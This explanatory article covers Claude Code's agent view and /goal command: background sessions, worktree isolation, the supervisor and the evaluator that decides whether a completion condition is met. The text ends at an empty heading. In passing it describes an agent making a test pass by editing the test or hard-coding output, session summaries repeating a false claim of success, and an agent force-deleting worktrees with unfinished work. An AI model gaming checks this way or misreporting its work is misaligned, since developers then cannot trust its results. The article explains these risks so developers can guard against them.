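# Agent View and the /goal Command in Claude Code

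## What Anthropic released in May 2026

The AI company Anthropic released agent view and the `/goal` command on May 11, 2026, in the same update to Claude Code, its coding tool. Agent view is a single screen that lists the jobs Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is doing in the background on a developer's machine. With `/goal`, a developer describes the finished job in a sentence, and Claude keeps working until a second model judges that the work matches the description.

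Claude Code is a coding agent. It opens files, edits them, and runs commands to see whether the edits work, whereas an ordinary chatbot replies with text that the user must copy into the right file. The model does the reasoning, and Claude Code is the software that gives it these tools. Developers can use Claude Code in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), a code editor, a desktop app, or a browser. Most of these require a Claude subscription or an account on Anthropic's developer console, according to Anthropic's *Overview*. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on May 22, 2025, almost a year before the two features appeared.

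### From a request to a pull request

Suppose a developer maintains a website, and a test that checks whether a registered user can log in starts failing. The website's code is in a repository, a project folder with a recorded history of its changes. The developer opens a terminal in that folder, starts Claude Code and types "fix the failing login test".

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes nearly the same request in six steps. Claude runs the tests to see what fails, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. Nobody scripts this order in advance. If the error points to the code that compares passwords, Claude looks there next, and if the second test run still fails, it goes back to reading. Once the tests pass or Claude needs information only the developer has, it writes a reply and stops.

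Everything between the developer's message and that reply is one turn. A turn can be a one-line answer or a chain of dozens of actions. The developer might then try logging in by hand and ask for a second test that covers a wrong password, which starts another turn. A session is the whole conversation and the work done in it. Claude Code saves a record of the session, called the transcript, on the developer's machine. It contains the messages, the commands Claude ran and their output. The transcript lets the developer close the terminal and continue the conversation the next day. A new session starts without the history of the old one.

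Claude's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The conversation, the files Claude has read, the command output and any standing instructions must all fit inside it. When a long session fills the window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic calls this compaction. The summary keeps the requests and the key pieces of code, but it may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation, such as "leave the payment code alone" if the developer wrote that only in the first message.

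The permission mode determines how often Claude stops to ask for approval. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it edits a file or runs a command, so even the small login fix may pause several times in one turn. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the actions and blocks the risky ones, which removes most of the questions. Auto mode was still new in May 2026. According to Anthropic's weekly *What's new* digests, it was first previewed in late March and reached the cheaper Pro plan in the week of May 18, just after the release of agent view and `/goal`. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14.

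Claude stops to ask these approval questions, and it also stops at the end of each turn. Auto mode removes only the approval questions, so a developer who has switched them all off still has to write a new message each time Claude finishes a turn.

When the login test passes, the fix exists only in the developer's copy of the code. The developer, or Claude on request, then opens a pull request to get the fix into the version that colleagues share. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a line of work in the repository) into another. Colleagues can comment on the change and ask for corrections before anyone merges it.

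### Terminal tabs and "keep going"

While Claude works on the login test, the developer has little to do and can open a second terminal to start a session on another task, and then a third. Anthropic's announcement of the new screen, *Agent view in Claude Code*, described the result as a row of terminal tabs, or a grid of them in tmux (a program that divides one terminal window into several), plus an "overloaded mental ledger" of what needs attention next. A user's guide, *Claude Code Agent View Explained* (2026), gives a first-hand example of a developer with six projects across three repositories and three open tabs, who could find out which session was waiting for an answer only by clicking into each one. A session that has stopped to ask a question makes no progress until somebody notices, so hidden tabs cause delays as well as irritation.

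The other complaint concerns a single long job. Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* gives the example of migrating code across 200 files to a new system or a new version of something it depends on. Claude completes a turn and stops with much of the job left, so the developer types "keep going" every few minutes for an hour. The newsletter argues that the bottleneck is the person pressing enter, not the model.

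The pause between turns is sometimes useful. *Getting started with loops*, a June 30, 2026 post by Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner of Anthropic, describes ordinary turn-by-turn work, in which Claude stops when it judges the task complete or finds that it needs more context, and the user then checks the result by hand and writes the next prompt. A program could replace a developer who types "keep going" without looking, but a developer who reads the changes first is inspecting the work. Any command that removes the pause also removes that inspection, unless something replaces it.

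With `/goal`, the user instead writes a completion condition, a sentence stating what must be true for the work to count as done. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) has an example that would suit the broken login: "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". The folder `test/auth` would hold the login tests, and a lint step automatically checks for sloppy or suspicious code. After each turn, a second model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition holds. If it does not, Claude starts another turn.

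Neither complaint is backed by measurements. Anthropic's announcement includes no count of tabs or hours lost, and the newsletter's hour of typing is an illustration. Still, there is little reason to doubt that heavy users ran into both problems, since each session occupies its own terminal and each turn ends by returning control to the user.

### Version 2.1.139 and the days after it

Anthropic typically updates Claude Code several times a week. It released version 2.1.139 on May 11, with agent view and `/goal` listed first in the release notes. The notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.139*, describe agent view as "a single list of every Claude Code session — running, blocked on you, or done". They label it a "Research Preview", a term Anthropic uses for features that it has released but may still change. A developer opens the list by typing `claude agents`.

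Agent view lists only background sessions, which keep running with no terminal window attached. A session open in an ordinary terminal doesn't appear in the list until the developer moves it to the background with `/bg`, a command Anthropic included in its announcement.

The notes describe `/goal` as "set a completion condition and Claude keeps working across turns until it's met". From the start, the command worked in interactive sessions, in sessions that a script starts with a single prompt (the `-p` option), and in Remote Control, which lets a user steer a session on a computer from a phone or browser. A small panel showed the elapsed time, the number of turns and the tokens used.

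Anthropic offered agent view on its Pro, Max, Team, Enterprise and Claude API plans, under the usual rate limits. The `/goal` documentation lists technical requirements but doesn't specify any plans.

The `/goal` command requires hooks, which are actions that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points in a session. Some users and companies switch hooks off, and on their machines the first version of `/goal` hung, showing an indicator that never resolved. On May 12, in version 2.1.140, Anthropic replaced the endless indicator with a clear message (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.140*), but the command still doesn't work on those machines. The same update fixed two faults in the service that runs background sessions. A new session could fail if the service was about to shut down for lack of work, and the service sometimes failed to start on computers with corporate security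 software.

Anthropic made more corrections to agent view within days. On May 13, it moved sessions that had finished their task but left a command running from the "Working" group to "Completed". On May 14, it added options for choosing the model and permission mode of sessions started from the screen. Until May 15, sessions started there ignored the user's default permission mode and ran in auto mode. Such corrections are to be expected in a preview, but the last fault was more than cosmetic because it let Claude act without asking people who had chosen to be asked.

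### The conference did not include agent view

Anthropic's weekly digest for May 4–8 lists neither agent view nor `/goal`, and the digest for the following week lists both. Some guides give an earlier launch date. *Claude Code Agent View Explained* says Anthropic launched agent view on May 6 at Code w/ Claude, the company's developer conference in San Francisco. Anthropic issued three updates to Claude Code that day, with changes such as loading a plugin from a web address and a fix for the VS Code extension on Windows, but none contained agent view or `/goal`.

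Accounts of the conference agree with the changelog. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) lists higher usage limits and four additions to Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents in the cloud, but not agent view. Agent view is also missing from InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve*, which reports a session where Dickson Tsai of the Claude Code team showed recent work on the tool, including auto mode, a redesigned desktop app with split views, and routines, which run prompts on a schedule or in response to an event.

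The mistake is understandable. Much of what the audience saw concerned agents that work unattended, and Willison (2026) noted in *Live blog* that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said routines now build a lot of his code. Outcomes, one of the four cloud additions, has a separate grader send an agent's work back for revision until it is good enough, which is similar to the idea behind `/goal`. Anthropic also dated its recap May 12, a day after the release, but wrote that the conference had taken place "this week", which could lead a reader to place the conference and agent view in the same few days. A copy of Claude Code from the conference week is older than 2.1.139 and has neither agent view nor `/goal`.

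### Where both features stand at the end of 2026

Agent view is still a research preview almost seven months after its release. Anthropic said so in its documentation in late November 2026 and warned that the interface and keyboard shortcuts may change. The notes for version 2.1.335, which Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* first recorded on December 3, contain no change to that status.

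Agent view has become more central to Claude Code, although it is labeled a research preview. Pressing the left arrow key on an empty prompt now opens it from an ordinary session, and developers can set it as the first screen they see when they start Claude Code. In July, Anthropic added a colored word for each session's state and a model-written headline to its rows. Auto mode also began as a research preview, and Anthropic made it the default on three plans within five months, so the label does not stop the company from building on a feature or putting it in front of most users.

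Anthropic did not label `/goal` a preview in May and does not now, but it has added features to the command since. Since version 2.1.227, released on August 10, Claude can propose a completion condition, which the user accepts or declines (Tech Dev Notes, *Claude Code 2.1.227*, 2026). Later in August, Anthropic added periodic check-ins for goals that are waiting on a slow background task. In September, it added notices that show why a goal has stalled after an error and whether Claude Code will retry automatically.

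## Agent view and the sessions behind it

Typing `claude` in a terminal starts an interactive session, which ends when the terminal closes. The developer can resume it later, but Claude does nothing in the meantime. A background session is the same kind of conversation with the same tools, but it doesn't need a terminal. A service on the developer's machine, called the supervisor, hosts it as a separate process.

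Anthropic counts every session in agent view as a background session, even when someone has it open in a terminal. The `/status` command prints `interactive` for a session tied to its terminal, and `background job · attached` or `background job · unattended` for a background session. If someone closes the window in the middle of a turn, an interactive session ends, while a background session keeps running.

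New background sessions start from agent view's input line, or from the shell with `claude --bg` and a task description. A conversation moved with `/bg` continues in the background even if Claude is in the middle of a response.

### Three tasks from dispatch to result

Anthropic's documentation suggests a typical set of jobs for the screen: fixing a bug, reviewing a pull request and investigating a flaky test (one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although the code has not changed). Suppose the developer with the broken login has all three to do. They type `claude agents` in the website's folder and see an empty table with an input line at the bottom.

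They describe the login bug and press Enter, which starts the first session. The second description starts another session, because text entered on this line never goes to an existing one. After the third, the table has three rows under Working, each with an animated icon and a short name that a small Claude model generated from the prompt.

The bug fix session is the first to stop. Claude has found that login fails for accounts whose passwords are stored in an old format, and it asks whether to convert the passwords or support both formats. The row moves to Needs input, its icon turns yellow, and its text changes to the question. The developer selects the row and opens the peek panel, a small pane that shows the full question, how long the session has been waiting, and a reply box. Since Claude offered fixed choices, the panel numbers them. The developer picks one, and the session resumes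 without the developer opening the transcript.

The review stops because Claude has read a colleague's change and wants to post its comments on GitHub, which the developer's settings don't allow without approval. This row also appears under Needs input, but a reply from the peek panel won't unblock it, because messages to a session paused on a permission prompt wait in a queue. To answer the prompt, the developer has to attach, which means opening the full session in the terminal. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the September 2026 edition of the same documentation, still told users to answer such prompts by typing a reply. A developer who learned the screen then could type "yes" and find the review still waiting an hour later.

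Attaching replaces the table with the whole conversation, and Claude posts a short recap of what happened while the developer was away. The developer approves the comments and returns to the table. Detaching never stops the session. Claude Code takes the pull request's number from the output of the command that posted the comments and adds a link to the pull request in the session's row.

The flaky test takes longest because Claude has to run it many times, all within one turn, to catch a failure. The developer suspects the cause and types "check the code that reads the clock" in the peek panel. The message waits in the session's queue until the current response finishes. Only a reply of exactly `/stop` halts the session at once. Claude finds that the test fails when it runs across midnight, fixes it, and ends with a report of what it did and where the work is. Claude Code prompts Claude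 for such a report at the end of every background job. For the review, the report can be the answer itself.

The bug fix ends in a draft pull request, and a label such as `#2048` appears at the right edge of its row. The number is grey for a draft, yellow while checks or reviews are pending or a check has failed, green when the checks have passed and no review is blocking the pull request, and purple once it has merged. Anthropic advises developers to review and merge when the number turns green.

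A finished session's icon is also green, but it is weaker evidence than the number, which depends on checks of the code. The icon shows only that the task finished without an error, and the session can still have made the wrong fix.

### Four groups, six states

Agent view sorts its rows into four groups:

| Group | Sessions in it | What the developer has to do |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ready for review | Have an open pull request that needs review or has failing checks | Review it, or get the checks to pass |
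| Needs input | Wait for an answer, an approval or something else only the user can supply | Reply or attach |
| Working | Are running tools or writing a response | Nothing yet |
| Completed | Have finished, failed or been stopped | Read the result, or find out why there is none |

The icons follow a different scheme, with six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. A session that ended in an error has a red icon and one that the user stopped has a grey icon, but both appear under Completed with the green ones.

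Anthropic does not explain why failed sessions appear under "Completed", but it makes sense if the groups sort sessions by the attention they need. A failed session is no longer running and has no question pending, so it has more in common with a finished session than with anything under "Working". The heading is still misleading, because someone who reads "Completed" and skips the icons will think a failed session succeeded.

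This is easier to miss in a long list, because completed sessions that don't fit on the screen fold into a single line such as "… 6 more". Anthropic promised in its September documentation that failures would always stay visible, but the November edition doesn't include that promise.

Subagents don't have their own rows in agent view, and neither do members of an agent team, an experimental arrangement in which one Claude directs others. When Claude starts three subagents inside the flaky-test session, the table still shows one row, and the session counts as working as long as any of them is running. According to Anthropic, a subagent reports its results to the conversation that started it, while a session in agent view reports only to the user. Each row therefore represents a job that the developer assigned and whose results they have to collect.

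The table also omits sessions open in other terminals, although `claude agents --json`, which prints the list for use by other programs, includes live interactive sessions. Leaving them off the screen is a reasonable design decision, since each already has a window where Claude can ask questions. But it means the table doesn't show everything Claude is doing on the machine, so a developer who forgets a terminal on another desktop will not find it here.

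The time at the end of each row counts from the session's creation, so a session marked "2h" may have been waiting for an answer for two hours or for ten seconds. Only the peek panel shows the waiting time. Anthropic's launch post instead described the row as showing when the user last interacted with the session, which would be a better guide to neglected questions.

### How current the rows are

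While Claude works, the text in these rows changes at most once every 15 seconds, which is too slow to call real-time because an agent can read several files and change one of them in that time. Claude Code takes these updates from the session's own recent output without calling a model. When a turn ends, a Haiku-class model (the smallest kind of Claude) writes a new summary, and during a long turn it rewrites the summary every few minutes. Each summary requires a short request, which the user pays for like any other.

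Fifteen seconds is fast enough for deciding which session to open. Anthropic states this limit only for the text, not the icons. A developer doesn't have to watch the table to learn that a question has come up. While agent view is open, Claude Code sends a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails. In an ordinary session, a counter at the bottom of the window shows how many background sessions are waiting and refreshes about every ten seconds.

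The source of a row's text is a more serious limitation than its age. A working row shows the session's own report, and the end-of-turn summary is that report shortened by a small model. If Claude wrongly writes that it has fixed the midnight failure, the row repeats the mistake. Until version 2.1.205, a row could show the raw command that Claude was running, which was harder to read but was direct evidence of the activity. Anthropic replaced it with the session's own one-line report. The documentation gives no error rate for the summaries.

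The states can also be wrong. A session waiting for permission to contact a network host appeared under Working until Anthropic fixed the error in version 2.1.212. Such errors are awkward on this screen because a developer has no reason to look at a session that seems busy.

### A separate copy for each session

Parallel sessions in one folder can disrupt each other's work. Vonk (2026), in *Your Claude Code sessions can now reach each other*, describes losing an afternoon to two ordinary sessions that shared a directory. One switched branches to finish a pull request. The other did not detect the change, and committed and pushed its fix. Git reported that everything was up to date, but the fix was on a branch nobody was looking at. Vonk has since given each session its own worktree, and the problem has not come back.

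In agent view, a dispatched session starts in the developer's own folder, where it can read everything. By default, Claude moves the session into a new worktree in the subfolder `.claude/worktrees/` before its first edit, which gives it separate files and a separate branch. Until then, Claude Code blocks Claude's editing tools from changing the shared files. A session that only reads code, such as a review, doesn't need to move.

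The new worktree normally starts from the default branch on the remote (the shared copy of the repository, such as on GitHub), so it does not contain the developer's unpushed commits or the edits other sessions are making. It can also be slightly out of date, because Claude Code fetches that branch only if nobody has fetched the repository in the last 24 hours. The `worktree.baseRef` setting can make worktrees start from the developer's current commit instead, which suits work on an unfinished feature.

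A new worktree also lacks files that git doesn't track. Many projects keep database addresses and passwords for local testing in an untracked file called `.env`. Without it, the login test could fail for a reason unrelated to the login bug, and Claude might spend its first minutes on the wrong problem. If the project lists such files in `.worktreeinclude`, Claude Code copies them into each new worktree. Installed software packages are also missing by default, so Claude or the developer has to reinstall them.

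Once the session is in its worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to the main copy, commands that would run there, and git commands that point there. It also rejects a command if it cannot tell from the text whether any git commands inside it would stay in the worktree. These checks look only at paths, folders and the wording of commands, and do not track what a command writes. An ordinary `cp` that copies a file into the main copy therefore passes them, and only the session's permission and sandbox settings can stop it. The checks are good protection against accidental changes outside the worktree, but they would not contain a program designed to escape it.

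Several kinds of session get no new worktree. The one most likely to surprise people is a conversation moved to the background with `/bg`. It keeps editing the same files, often ones the developer has open, so a developer who continues working in that folder is sharing files with Claude. Anthropic's September documentation included these sessions in the isolation rule, but the November edition exempts them.

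A session that starts inside an existing worktree stays there. Worktree isolation doesn't apply to edits outside the working directory, and a project can turn it off. In a folder without git, Claude Code can't create a worktree unless the project supplies a script for its own version control system. Anthropic advises against running parallel sessions on the same files in such folders.

### Commits, pushes and deleted work

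Work left only in a temporary copy is lost when the copy is deleted, so Claude Code instructs Claude to commit its changes before it finishes, without asking, and to push the branch if the repository has a remote. Claude opens a draft pull request if the task calls for one. The instructions forbid pushing to `main` or `master`, merging, and force-pushing, which overwrites the history on the remote. Before version 2.1.198, Claude asked the developer first.

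Pushing without asking makes the work safer but also exposes it to everyone who can read the remote. Developers who don't want that can say in the task or the project's standing instructions that they handle git themselves, and Claude then leaves it to them. Claude still asks before it commits or switches branches in a copy it did not isolate itself, for example when the project has turned isolation off. The ban on merging is an instruction to the model, so it is weaker than the worktree checks, which reject the command.

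In agent view, one keypress stops a session and another within two seconds deletes it, along with the worktree Claude made for it and any uncommitted changes inside. The shell command `claude rm`, however, keeps a worktree that has uncommitted changes. The transcript survives either way, but it is not a copy of the files.

Commits are better protected, because Claude Code refuses to delete a session if the worktree holds commits that it cannot confirm are saved elsewhere. Version 2.1.208 introduced this refusal, and earlier versions could destroy the commits. A developer who wants to delete the commits anyway can usually override the refusal with a second, explicit step, which Anthropic describes in its list of error messages.

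A session that finishes normally should have nothing uncommitted, unless the developer told Claude to leave git alone. The risk of losing uncommitted work is mostly in sessions that failed or that someone stopped halfway, and those are listed under Completed with the successful ones. Agent view can delete a whole group after one confirmation, so a developer who clears Completed at the end of the week may delete half a day's unfinished edits along with twenty sessions whose fixes were already merged.

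Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes such a loss first-hand, although agent view did not cause it. The author had agreed to clean up all worktrees, and Claude used git to force-remove them one after another. The branches still had the last commits, but the half-finished features were gone. In a closer parallel, *Archiving an agent deletes its dirty worktree without confirmation*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that archiving an agent can remove its worktree along with the uncommitted changes, and that restoring the agent brings back only the conversation.

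Claude Code's automatic cleanup is safer than its delete key. It periodically removes old worktrees from background sessions but keeps any with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits. A developer who is unsure about a row can leave it in the list.

### Two fixes that conflict

Separate copies keep sessions from overwriting each other, but someone still has to combine the results. Suppose the login fix and the flaky-test fix both change the helper function that creates a test user. The first adds a password format, and the second rewrites the same lines to use a fixed clock. Both worktrees start from the same version of the main branch. Both pull requests pass their checks, and their numbers turn green. After the developer merges the login fix, git cannot merge the other one automatically because both change the same lines.

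Git gives no warning about the more dangerous kind of conflict. If the login fix renames the helper and the flaky-test fix adds a call to the old name in another file, the two merge cleanly and the tests break afterwards. Each set of checks gave the right result for its own branch, but neither ran on the combined code.

*Parallel subagents*, a set of slides from UT Austin, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that separate worktrees eliminate coordination conflicts. It advises running only tasks that are independent of each other. Anthropic also recommends agent view for independent tasks, and recommends worktrees where tasks touch the same files. Worktrees help there because each fix arrives complete and the developer can review it separately. But they postpone conflicts from the middle of the work to the merge, when git can detect the simpler ones. Agent view gives no early warning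 of these conflicts, and none of the documented pull request colors indicates one.

The developer can resolve the conflict by hand or ask the second session to do it, which is often quicker because that session still has the reasoning behind its change. The request should be explicit, because Claude's standing instructions may rule out both of the usual ways to update a branch that is already on the remote. They forbid force-pushing, which is needed after rewriting the branch, and they forbid "merging" without specifying whether that includes merging the main branch into the session's own branch.

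A developer who knows in advance that the tasks overlap would do better to wait for the first fix before starting the second, or to use `/fork`, which copies a conversation into a new background session. If the original session has moved into a worktree with its own branch, Claude Code tells the copy to build on that branch when its task depends on the earlier work.

Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* documents how sessions can also exchange messages. The developer could ask the login session to tell the other one about the changed helper. According to Vonk, sessions can send each other only text, not files or conversation history, and a message arrives between two of the receiving session's actions. Text is enough to say "I renamed the test-user helper", but someone has to notice that the other session needs to be told.

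### What the supervisor keeps alive

Claude Code starts the supervisor the first time a developer opens agent view or sends a session to the background. Each session runs as a separate process under it. The supervisor leaves a process running while Claude is working, while a terminal is attached, or while the session is paused on a permission prompt or another dialog. Running subagents and scheduled tasks that have not started yet both count as work.

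When a finished session has had no terminal attached for about an hour, the supervisor stops its process to free memory and leaves the conversation on disk. When the developer next replies or attaches, a new process resumes the conversation, so the only noticeable effect is a short delay.

The same happens to a session that ends its turn with an ordinary question, because Anthropic counts it as waiting for the next message. The bug-fix session, which asked about password formats, could lose its process over a long lunch, while the review session, paused on a permission prompt, would keep its process. Pinning a row keeps an idle process alive. If the machine runs low on memory, the supervisor stops idle sessions sooner, then pinned ones if that frees no memory.

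If a session's process crashes, the supervisor restarts it. Shell commands and subagents that Claude was running in the background carry over to the new process, but monitors, which watch for some event, do not. If the supervisor itself dies, sessions on macOS and Linux stop after about a minute unless a new supervisor connects. Reopening agent view starts one.

An automatic update restarts the supervisor on the new version and then moves the idle sessions over. It does not interrupt sessions that are working, attached or waiting for the user.

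Putting the computer to sleep pauses its sessions without ending them, and the supervisor does not count that time as idle. A session interrupted mid-response may be unresponsive when the computer wakes. Opening it makes the supervisor restart the process, and the response continues.

### A shutdown in mid-task

Shutting down, by contrast, stops every running session. Suppose the laptop's battery runs out on Friday evening. The bug-fix session is waiting for the developer's answer, and the flaky-test session is mid-turn, with uncommitted edits in its worktree.

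If the developer restarts the laptop on Saturday, the bug fix is still under Needs input with its question. The flaky-test session shows as failed, though nothing went wrong with the task, because any session that was running at the shutdown and last made progress within 48 hours gets this label. It does not resume by itself, so the developer has to open it or reply, and ask it to continue. Claude then works from the saved conversation, and the edited files are still in the worktree.

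If the laptop stays off until Monday morning, more than 48 hours have passed, so the session shows as stopped, with a note that it ended while the background service was off. Opening the row brings up a confirmation prompt before the conversation resumes. Before version 2.1.248, such a session reappeared as a new failure at the top of the list, and pressing Enter once opened a conversation that could be weeks old.

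Whatever was running when the power failed is lost. Repeating a test run is harmless, but if Claude was halfway through changing a database, the transcript may not show how far it got, so the developer should check the database before typing "continue". Claude Code never automatically reruns shell commands that a developer dispatched as separate jobs, because a second run could do damage. It keeps their output only in memory, so a shutdown erases it.

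Recovery depends on the session's transcript, which can be lost. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that could silently overwrite one session's transcript with another's after a change of directory. Claude Code also regularly deletes old transcripts. If a stopped session's transcript is gone, the developer can only delete the row or rerun the original prompt from the start. Until version 2.1.248, Claude Code reran the prompt without asking as soon as someone opened the row.

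The conversation and the files normally survive a power cut, but a developer who sees the red "failed" label may delete the row in agent view, which would remove the uncommitted edits. A job that must run through the weekend needs a computer that stays on, or one of the cloud sessions that Anthropic offers separately under the name Projects.

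## How /goal decides whether to continue

Claude takes the completion condition as its task, and the second model, called the evaluator, uses it to judge whether the task is done. The command makes a difference only when Claude stops before the work is finished.

The documentation for the command, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, describes a loop with these steps:

1. The developer types `/goal` and the condition. This starts a turn immediately, without a separate prompt.
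2. Claude works until it would normally hand control back to the developer.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator.
4. The evaluator returns a verdict ("not yet met", "met" or "impossible") and a short reason.
5. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance, and the loop goes back to step 2. After "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and the developer gets control back.

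With a goal active, a turn ends when Claude tries to give control back, and the verdict settles whether the developer gets it.

The transcript shows each verdict, and pressing Ctrl+O shows the reason for it. Typing `/goal` alone prints the condition, the elapsed time, the number of turns evaluated, the tokens used and the latest reason. A session can have only one goal at a time, so a new goal replaces the old one. `/goal clear` removes the current goal.

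The evaluator cannot run commands or open files. It can use only what Claude has brought into the conversation, so a test result counts only if Claude ran the test and the output appears there. On Anthropic's own service, the evaluator is a Haiku model by default. A developer can choose another model with the `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_HAIKU_MODEL` setting, but this also changes the model that writes session titles and does other small background jobs.

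Claude Code resends the condition at every evaluation, so instructions in the condition still reach the evaluator after compaction has removed them from the conversation.

### Four turns on the login tests

The developer with the broken login could type Anthropic's example, `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`. A goal doesn't change the permission mode, so in Manual mode Claude would still ask before running the tests. In this illustration, the developer uses auto mode and the folder holds 14 tests.

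In the first turn, Claude runs all 14 tests and three fail. It fixes the code that compares passwords, reruns only the login test, sees it pass, and reports that login works again. The evaluator can read all of this, but it finds no passing run of the whole folder and no lint output, so it returns "not yet met". The reason it gives might be that two other tests were still failing and that Claude has not run the lint step.

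Claude starts the second turn with that reason. It fixes the other two failures and reruns the folder's tests, and all 14 pass. Then it writes "All tests pass" and stops. The evaluator now has a full passing run but still no lint output, so it returns "not yet met" again.

In the third turn, Claude runs the lint step, which warns about an unused function. Claude deletes the function, and a second lint run is clean. The conversation now contains evidence for both halves of the condition, but the tests ran before the deletion, which may have broken one of them. A strict evaluator would require another test run, while a lenient one would return "met" and the goal would clear with the final code untested.

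If the evaluator is strict, Claude uses a short fourth turn to run both commands without editing anything. The output shows 14 passing tests and a clean lint step. The evaluator returns "met", so Claude Code clears the goal and records it in the transcript as achieved.

Anthropic's example condition names two results but doesn't require both to describe the same version of the code, so the evaluator has to judge whether the third turn meets it. Adding "both run after the last edit" would add that requirement.

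### The Stop hook underneath

Anthropic built `/goal` on the Stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs when Claude is about to stop and that can make Claude continue. Developers normally write Stop hooks in a settings file, where they apply to every session the file covers. `/goal` creates one for the current session only. Like hooks in settings files, `/goal` works only in folders the user has marked as trusted.

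Some Stop hooks run a script. The one behind `/goal` sends a prompt to a model instead, and the model has to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Anthropic defines three fields for the answer in its hooks reference: `ok`, `reason` and `impossible`. They correspond to the three verdicts as follows:

| Verdict | Evaluator's answer | What Claude Code does |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Not yet met | `ok` is false, with a reason | Gives Claude the reason as its next instruction |
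| Met | `ok` is true | Clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | `ok` is false and `impossible` is true, with a reason | Clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

The reason becomes Claude's next instruction, so a specific reason such as "the lint step has not run" is more useful than "the condition does not hold," which leaves Claude to find out why.

The hooks reference describes a "not yet met" answer as continuing the same turn, while the `/goal` documentation describes the same event as starting another turn. Like the `/goal` documentation, the status view counts each evaluated stretch of work as a separate turn.

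Developers who want a check that doesn't depend on the conversation can write their own Stop hook. For example, a script could run the login tests and block Claude from stopping until they pass. A script hook has ten minutes by default, while a hook that prompts a model has 30 seconds and a single model call. Claude Code also has agent hooks, which start a subagent that can read files, search the code and run commands before it answers. The subagent gets up to 50 turns and 60 seconds by default. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

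For the login tests, a script is the stronger check. It can determine whether the 14 tests pass, and it would rerun them on the final code, which the lenient evaluator did not require in the third turn. `/goal` is more convenient because it takes one sentence instead of a settings file and a program, and the sentence can describe things that are tedious to script, such as whether a changelog mentions every change merged this week.

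### What makes a condition usable

For a condition that has to hold up over many turns, Anthropic recommends including one measurable end state, a stated way for Claude to prove it has reached that state, and any constraints on what must not change. The condition can also include a limit on turns or time, and it can be up to 4,000 characters long.

For the website, such a condition could read:

```text
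/goal "npm test -- test/auth" exits 0 and "npm run lint" reports
no warnings, both run after the last edit; no file in test/ is
modified; or stop after 10 turns
```

Here `npm` runs the project's tests and lint step, and "exits 0" means a command returned the number 0, which signals success. The evaluator can look for two specific commands in the conversation, compare their output with the condition, and check whether an edit came after them.

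By contrast, `/goal make the login code robust` sets a vague condition. Claude might add some input checks, write that the login code is now robust, and stop. According to Daily Dose of DS, a vague condition gives the evaluator nothing concrete to check because no command's result would prove that it was met. The evaluator can accept Claude's description, which in effect lets Claude judge its own work, or it can keep Claude working on improvements.

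A developer can often replace a vague goal with a list of cases. For example, "Login rejects an empty password, an unknown user and a locked account, and a passing test covers each" is narrower than "robust", but it specifies what the developer wants, and Claude can demonstrate it.

The constraints matter because Claude can make a failing test pass by changing the test. The Taiwanese news report *AI 助理不再瞎忙！解析 Claude Code /goal 指令高效運用關鍵* (葉, 2026) describes a longer example from the technology site XDA. XDA's condition required a small Java program called Zoo to compile and pass its test. It also prohibited Claude from modifying the test file or hard-coding the expected output, which had to come from the program's own logic. Claude produced an answer in about 25 minutes and used 46,000 tokens.

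XDA's two constraints differ in how easily the evaluator can check them. An edit to the test file normally shows up in the conversation, but the evaluator can judge whether the printed lines come from the program's logic only if Claude has displayed the relevant code. It helps to write the evidence into the condition, for example by requiring Claude to print the final version of the function or a list of the files it changed. Anthropic's best practices similarly recommend having Claude show the command it ran and the result instead of asserting success.

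The same applies to conditions that don't involve tests. Anthropic's documentation includes this one, which a script can start with a single command:

```text
claude -p "/goal CHANGELOG.md has an entry for every PR merged this week"
```

The evaluator needs both the list of merged pull requests and the entries in the file to judge whether any entries are missing. It can compare the two if Claude fetches the list, adds the missing entries and prints the finished file, but it can't check the result if Claude only reports that it has added all the entries. When run this way, the command normally prints nothing until the goal ends, so a long run can look stuck. Another output setting shows each message as it arrives.

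Some of the tasks that Anthropic suggests for `/goal` are easier to judge than others. Counting is enough to check whether a large file has been split into parts under a size limit, or whether a list of issues is empty, although an empty list doesn't show that Claude resolved each issue well. "Implement a design document until all its acceptance criteria hold" is only as checkable as the criteria. A criterion like "the page feels fast" has the same problem as "robust".

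### A limit on turns is part of the sentence

In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (June 2026), Claude must get the homepage's Lighthouse score to 90 or above, but "stop after 5 tries". Lighthouse rates web pages from 0 to 100. The post recommends pass counts and score thresholds because Claude then doesn't have to decide what is good enough.

Claude reports its progress against the five-try limit in each turn, and the evaluator, a separate model, judges from those reports whether Claude has reached it. Claude Code does not enforce the limit with a counter, so either model could get the count wrong. This method is probably good enough to keep a goal from running all night, but not for a developer who needs an exact limit.

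The wording of a condition also affects what the record means. A condition like "the tests pass, or stop after 10 turns" is true after ten turns even if the tests still fail. The evaluator has no separate verdict for reaching a limit, so Claude Code may well record the goal as achieved. The reason next to the verdict should show which half of the condition was true.

When a developer resumes a session with an active goal, Claude Code restores the condition but resets the turn count, timer and token figure in the status view. Claude's earlier progress reports are still in the conversation, so the evaluator may count seven turns, for example, while the status view shows two.

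### When Claude stops making progress

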